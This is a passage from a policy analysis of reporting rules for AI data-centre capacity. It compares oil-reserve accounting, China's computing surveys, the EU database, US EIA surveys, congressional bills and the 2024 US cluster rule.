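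If the buildings succeeded or failed independently, the proved total would still be 600 megawatts, but the total including probable capacity would drop to 700 and the total including possible capacity to 800. Because the proved total is fairly robust, a regulator could require companies to report it and leave the other two optional, as the SEC does for oil.

The yearly account of changes in reserves may be the most useful part of oil reporting. Companies must show how much of their undeveloped reserves they converted to developed reserves and what they spent doing so. They also list discoveries, purchases, sales and corrections separately. CoreWeave's published figures are enough for a rough version of this account, assuming that contracted power includes active power.

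| CoreWeave's contracted power not yet active (MW) | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 940 | 2,250 |
| Net new contracts | +1,800 | +1,500 |
| Became active | −490 | −850 |
| At the end | 2,250 | 2,900 |

CoreWeave activated the equivalent of about half of its opening stock in 2025, and 38 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. At the 2026 pace, it would need about two and a half years to activate the remaining 2,900 megawatts. But lost contracts may not be visible in the "net new contracts" row. If CoreWeave had lost 300 megawatts of contracts and signed 1,800 megawatts of new ones in 2026, the table would look the same. An oil company would have to list a significant loss of reserves separately.

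The analogy is weaker in other respects. The amount of oil in the ground stays uncertain even after drilling begins, whereas the size of a data centre is known from its design and the doubt is about whether and when it will open. That depends on lenders, utilities and permit offices, and no single profession is trained to judge all of them. An engineer could sign for operational megawatts, and an auditor could check the permits and power agreements. This could follow the model of mining, where several qualified persons can share responsibility for one report.

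Oil companies must also show that their reserves are profitable, using the average price over the previous 12 months. Computing has no comparable public price, and Volozh's figures for a single company differ by a factor of two depending on lease length. A signed customer contract would be a more practical test, though it would exclude capacity a company builds for its own use.

The five-year limit would also need changing, because almost any announced building would qualify under it. Even the slowest gigawatt site in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison took less than four years. A three-year limit would move the last part of Nebius's 5 gigawatts into a less certain category.

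Finally, when companies share ownership of an oil field, oil rules have each one report only its net share. A landlord, a cloud company and an AI developer each have a right to the same whole building, so there are no shares to add up. Capacity reporting would need a rule that assigns each megawatt to one of them, probably the chip owner, because its chips determine how much computing the building provides. The other two could report the same megawatt on a separate line that analysts leave out of industry totals.

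## Capacity reporting to governments

Securities rules let listed companies choose their own measures of capacity, and they don't cover most private companies. A government can instead send every operator the same form. China and the European Union already do this, and in November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a regular national survey. Of the three, only China has asked for chip counts and covered unbuilt sites.

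### China's surveys

In spring 2025 China's planning commission, industry ministry and data administration ordered a nationwide survey of computing capacity, and local officials collected the answers. A notice from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2025), shows that the survey covered built, under-construction and proposed sites for both ordinary and AI computing. Companies had to report each site's investment, computing capacity, standard racks, design PUE and share of green electricity. They also had to report the number of chips, the share of those chips made in China, and the rack occupancy, which is the share of racks that hold equipment.

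Every answer had to describe the situation at 24:00 on 31 March 2025. The commission issued the notice on 17 April and wanted the forms back by 22 April, on paper and on a USB stick. In principle, companies couldn't change a figure once they had filed it. The commission promised to trace errors back to the company responsible. It also banned companies from leaking or selling the survey data, and threatened severe but unspecified punishment.

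The three statuses are broader than the five stages used here. "Built" would cover both the operational and the energised buildings at the example campus, and "proposed" would presumably cover the approved and planned ones. Rack occupancy restores some of the lost detail. On 30 September 2026 the campus has three finished buildings, one of them half full, so its owner would report 83 per cent occupancy and 144,000 chips. An official could tell from those two figures that about half a building was empty.

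China's industry ministry also runs an older annual survey. For the 2023 round, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2024) collected data on sites with more than 100 standard racks, or 250 kilowatts. It used separate forms for sites in use, sites under construction, planned sites and edge data centres, which are small sites close to their users. A year later, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) told companies to register each site above the same size on a national online platform by 13 January 2025. Shanghai companies therefore reported the same buildings twice in a little over three months.

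Occupancy figures affect what gets built, because the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from China's industry ministry (MIIT), calls for closer monitoring of rack occupancy and stronger justification of new projects in areas where it is below 50 per cent. A local government that wants more data centres therefore has a reason to prefer high figures.

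Inspections would limit that temptation, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the surveys. The Shanghai notices mention neither quarterly reports nor field inspections. The claims about both come from Li and colleagues, whose employer is promoting its own unit of computing. These claims may describe a separate reporting system that runs alongside the surveys.

### From 788 to 1,882 exaflops

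China publishes national totals. The industry ministry put AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). That is 2.4-fold growth in nine months, equivalent to about 3.2-fold a year. Neither statement specifies the number format or whether the total includes sites under construction.

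A change in definition could explain most of the increase. If the ministry had switched from FP16 to FP8, the 788 exaflops would have become about 1,576 without any new chips, and real growth would have been only 19 per cent. Counting unfinished sites would have inflated the total in a similar way.

Real growth is the more likely explanation. The ministry announced no change alongside the new figure, and the industry standard for measuring computing capacity that Li and colleagues describe took effect only in June 2026. The growth rate is also close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the record for a single site. This evidence is not conclusive, because US export rules restrict China's access to the best chips, which might have been expected to slow growth. The ministry could settle the question by publishing the number format and restating the 2025 figure.

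The definition probably changed before June 2025. The ministry's 2023 plan set a target of 300 exaflops for 2025, of which AI computing would make up 35 per cent, or 105 exaflops. The June 2025 figure of 788 exaflops is 7.5 times that AI target. Li and colleagues say the plan's statistics use FP32, but 788 exaflops in FP32 would take almost 12 million H100s. With the usual overheads, those chips would need about 14 gigawatts of IT power, more than half of what China's 10.85 million standard racks could supply at the time. In FP16, the same total would take about 800,000 H100s and 1 gigawatt.

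The published AI totals are therefore probably in FP16 and not comparable with the 2023 target. If they are in FP16, the March 2026 figure is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, roughly a tenth of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### The European Union's database

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Under a 2024 regulation, operators report each site's name, owner, location, opening date, floor area and installed IT power, and its use of energy, water, renewable electricity and waste heat. They also report data traffic, storage and server capacity. The server capacity measure was designed for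 ordinary servers, and operators don't report the number or type of accelerators. They also don't report on sites that have not opened.

The EU directive requires operators to publish their information unless the law protects it as a trade secret, but the regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential. An operator could comply with both by publishing its own figures, although the trade-secret exception gives it an easy reason not to. Schmidt and Joyner blame technology companies for the confidentiality clause.

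The 36 per cent response rate in April 2026 is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to measure growth. If the 770 sites that reported were 36 per cent of the total, about 1,400 did not report. A published total covers only the sites that reported, so it can rise just because more operators comply. If the response rate went from 36 to 50 per cent and the additional sites had the same average IT power, the reported total would rise by 39 per cent with no new buildings. The Commission could avoid this by also publishing the change for sites that reported in both years.

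The directive leaves penalties to member states. It also required the Commission to consider minimum performance standards for data centres, which would be hard to justify with data from only a third of them.

### US surveys

The United States has no federal system for tracking how much electricity data centres use, as Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* pointed out in November 2026. It also has no general requirement for data centres to report their capacity. National figures come from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated that data centres could use 11.8 per cent of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. It combined equipment shipments with estimates of the electricity each device would use.

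Models can miss much of the electricity that data centres already use. In a comparison by Grist, a study that located large data centres and estimated their power put their use at about 15 per cent of Virginia's electricity sales, while the utility Dominion Energy estimates that data centres bought 28 per cent of the electricity it sold in the state last year. The study left out smaller sites, and Dominion doesn't serve the whole state, so the two figures would differ somewhat even if both were accurate.

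In a 2021 pilot to collect better data, the EIA approached 50 facilities and got nine usable responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). Compute Law Blog's *Energy and water use reporting for AI data centers* adds that only one of 20 privately owned data centres took part, that 90 per cent of answers omitted the number of servers, and that 80 per cent omitted PUE. In 2024 the agency began a survey of cryptocurrency miners under an emergency procedure, but stopped after an agreement in a Texas federal court and promised to destroy the data it had received.

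The EIA began again in March 2026 with three voluntary pilots, asking each of 196 companies to report on at least one data centre. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wanted a compulsory survey. They argued in a letter that Warren's office published that a 1974 energy law already lets the agency require data from major energy users. The EIA replied that the pilots were a necessary step towards a compulsory national survey and promised a second round in at least three more states. It planned to use the normal public notice and comment procedure, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

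The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) started the procedure for a new yearly survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. The first round, in 2027, would collect data for 2026. According to the notice, the survey would produce national statistics on energy use, but the notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer. The EIA is accepting comments until 26 January 2027.

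The EIA expects 1,400 respondents, which looks low because Compute Law Blog counts 1,066 facilities in the 2026 pilot areas alone. Many of those may be below the survey's one-megawatt threshold. Some of the rest could be filing together, because buildings that share power and cooling can file as one site, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). This would cut paperwork but hide how far each building had progressed. The example campus would file one form for ten buildings at five different stages.

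商傳媒, a Taiwanese news outlet, reports that Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December. The act requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which it already uses to collect sales data from utilities. Utilities could not report power from a customer's own turbines, such as those at Colossus 2.

Texas has gone further than the federal government. On the governor's orders, ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data-centre projects, and 95 per cent of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential. It later asked for permission to publish them, but only six projects had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT suspected that developers did not want to reveal exact locations, so it offered to replace GPS coordinates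 with the county.

The response rate in Texas is more than five times the 18 per cent that the EIA achieved in 2021, and well above the EU's. Confidentiality alone can't explain the gap with the EU, which also promises it. ERCOT has more influence over developers because they need its approval to connect to the grid. A government that ties reporting to a permit or a power connection may get more answers than one that relies on fines.

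### Bills before Congress

Most of the federal bills on data-centre reporting cover energy, water and pollution. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 would let the EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collect yearly electricity data from data centres and cryptocurrency miners. According to Compute Law Blog, the bill's threshold is 100 kilowatts, a tenth of the threshold in Form EIA-872.

A 2026 bill on AI's environmental impacts has a much higher threshold of 50 megawatts. Operators would file yearly reports with the EPA, which would publish them except for confidential commercial information (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). An operator six months late could face a penalty based on the size of its site and the length of the delay, though the bill doesn't set an amount. The 2024 version made reporting voluntary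 and had no threshold or penalties.

The 50-megawatt limit would apply to a group of connected buildings, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing a campus into small buildings. The exception for confidential information is the weaker point. If companies can claim it for installed power, as they do in Europe, the public reports might contain little about capacity.

Two other bills come closer to covering project stages. Compute Law Blog reports that Senator Dick Durbin's bill would require developers to estimate a proposed site's energy and water use for its first five years. Representative LaMonica McIver's bill would require developers to disclose a proposed site's location and electricity needs at least 180 days before taking any definitive step to build it. Neither bill would create an ongoing record of whether proposed sites are built.

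These bills would have to be reintroduced in the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027. Representative Greg Landsman plans to combine several proposals, including a ban on secrecy agreements between developers and public officials, into one bill (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*).

States have also started to legislate. Compute Law Blog counts more than 190 state bills on data centres in 2025, of which legislatures enacted over two dozen. Iowa now requires yearly reports on electricity purchases and backup fuel. New Jersey's governor vetoed a bill requiring energy and water reports and recommended anonymising the data. Some proposals are stricter than any federal one. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes draft text that would require owners of sites of at least 500 kilowatts to report monthly to a state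 energy commission.

### The 2024 proposed rule on computing clusters

The US government once set out to collect its own data on AI computing capacity. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order told companies with very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have made such reports quarterly. It would also have covered companies that planned to acquire a large enough cluster within six months. The bureau expected that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

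The rule defined a large cluster as one with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, excluding sparsity, and a fast network between its machines. It didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could be equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in FP8, 100,000 in FP16 or 1.5 million in FP32. The example campus's two operational buildings would be well over the threshold in FP8 or FP16 but far below it in FP32. A regulator would need to specify the format to make such a threshold enforceable.

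President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. The rule would have given officials data that no current American survey collects, including the names of companies about to acquire very large clusters. Because it depended on an executive order, a president could end it alone.

### A proposal for compulsory energy reports

In June 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued that Congress should require reporting by law. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* proposes a compulsory EIA survey, with standard definitions, covering IT equipment, cooling, power delivery, on-site generation and the size of each facility. AI data centres would also report how much electricity they use for training models and how much for running them. The EIA would anonymise and combine the answers before publishing them. An earlier ARI proposal,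 *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, would have had a third party anonymise the data.

Maksimov compares the situation to 1973, when an oil embargo left the US government without credible energy statistics and Congress responded by creating the agencies that became the EIA. Voluntary reporting has also failed to produce comparable data. A 2024 study of 13 large operators found that only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company.

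The proposal would not make capacity claims comparable by itself, because it deals mainly with electricity use and includes neither project stages nor chip counts. The requirement to report the split between training and running models would be the hardest part to pass, because companies would not want rivals to see it.

Maksimov also wants large data centres to follow NERC's reliability standards, which would require them to give grid operators technical data, including peak demand and operating schedules. 商傳媒 reports that NERC has since submitted to federal regulators a standard for data centres of 50 megawatts or more that are connected at 100 kilovolts or above.

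### Three systems compared

The table compares China's 2025 survey with the EU's database and the proposed American survey.

| | China | European Union | United States (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site | 250 kW in the yearly survey; no limit in the 2025 notice | 500 kW of installed IT power | 1 MW of IT design capacity |
| Stages | Built, under construction, proposed | Operating | Probably operating only |
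| Chips | Number and domestic share | Not requested | Questions not yet published |
| Date | 24:00 on 31 March 2025 | Previous calendar year, filed by 15 May | Previous year |
| Publication | National totals and some provincial ones | National and EU totals | National statistics |
| Enforcement | Companies answer for errors; no stated fine | Penalties set by each country; 36% had reported by April 2026 | Not clear whether answers are compulsory |

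The three systems would record different capacities for the example campus on 30 September 2026. The Chinese system would record all 1,000 megawatts of IT power, divided into 300 built, 300 under construction and 400 proposed. The EU figure would be about 250 megawatts, because it counts installed equipment and one building is half empty. The American form would probably show 300 megawatts, the design capacity of the three finished buildings. An analyst comparing national totals from the three systems would therefore need to adjust for project stage, empty racks and sites that didn't respond.

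### The case against new duties

The EIA estimates that Form EIA-872 would cost American companies about $1.16 million a year in total, or $827 per form for 8.7 hours of work. The sites it covers would each cost at least $38 million to build and equip at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. Even if the form cost ten times as much as the EIA estimates, that would be about 0.02 per cent of the price of the smallest site.

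A stronger objection is that operators don't have some of the data. A landlord who rents space to dozens of companies may not know how many servers they keep there, which could explain some of the blank answers in the 2021 pilot. Governments can ask the building's owner for its power capacity and project stage, and the chips' owner for their number and model.

Quarterly reports are frequent enough for the largest sites, and yearly reports are enough for the rest. Monthly reports would cost up to twelve times as much as yearly ones and would rarely show a change at any one site.

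The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, has argued that compulsory reporting unfairly penalises data centres, according to Compute Law Blog. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) reports that Levi, the coalition's president, made a similar complaint about a bill on electricity rates. But power-plant owners already report each generator's status to the EIA, so a data-centre survey would ask large electricity consumers for roughly the same information.

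Texas developers' reluctance to publish coordinates suggests that they take the security risks of disclosure seriously. The American proposal offers strong legal protection because the EIA would collect the data under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. That law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's answers and allows them to use the answers only for statistics. It can't prevent hacking, so the best protection is to collect no more than officials need.

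A company with a large American data centre campus could soon have to report to the EIA, the EPA, the state and the grid operator, each with its own definition of a data centre. Shanghai's two surveys in early 2025 show that reporting can overlap even when national ministries coordinate. A shared form would reduce the work, but the confidentiality law limits how far agencies can share the answers. If the EIA can use a company's answers only for statistics, the EPA can't use them to enforce a limit and a utility can't use them to plan a substation, so both would have to ask the company again.

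Agencies could get around this by collecting less sensitive facts, such as IT power, project stage and expected opening date, under a law that allows sharing. They could use the strict statistical law only for chip counts and how computing is split between training and other uses. Companies would still file some things twice, but they would need to work out only one set of definitions.

None of these objections is a strong reason to leave project stage out of Form EIA-872. Other parts of the US government want this information about data centres. In an October 2026 filing on PJM's rules for large electricity users, the Energy Department supported tracking whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). That would help regulators charge the cost of new power plants to the customers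 responsible for it. A survey of operating sites would miss cancelled projects, because they never open. The EIA would have to extend the form to sites that have a power agreement but have not yet opened. The deadline for asking it to do so is 26 January 2027.
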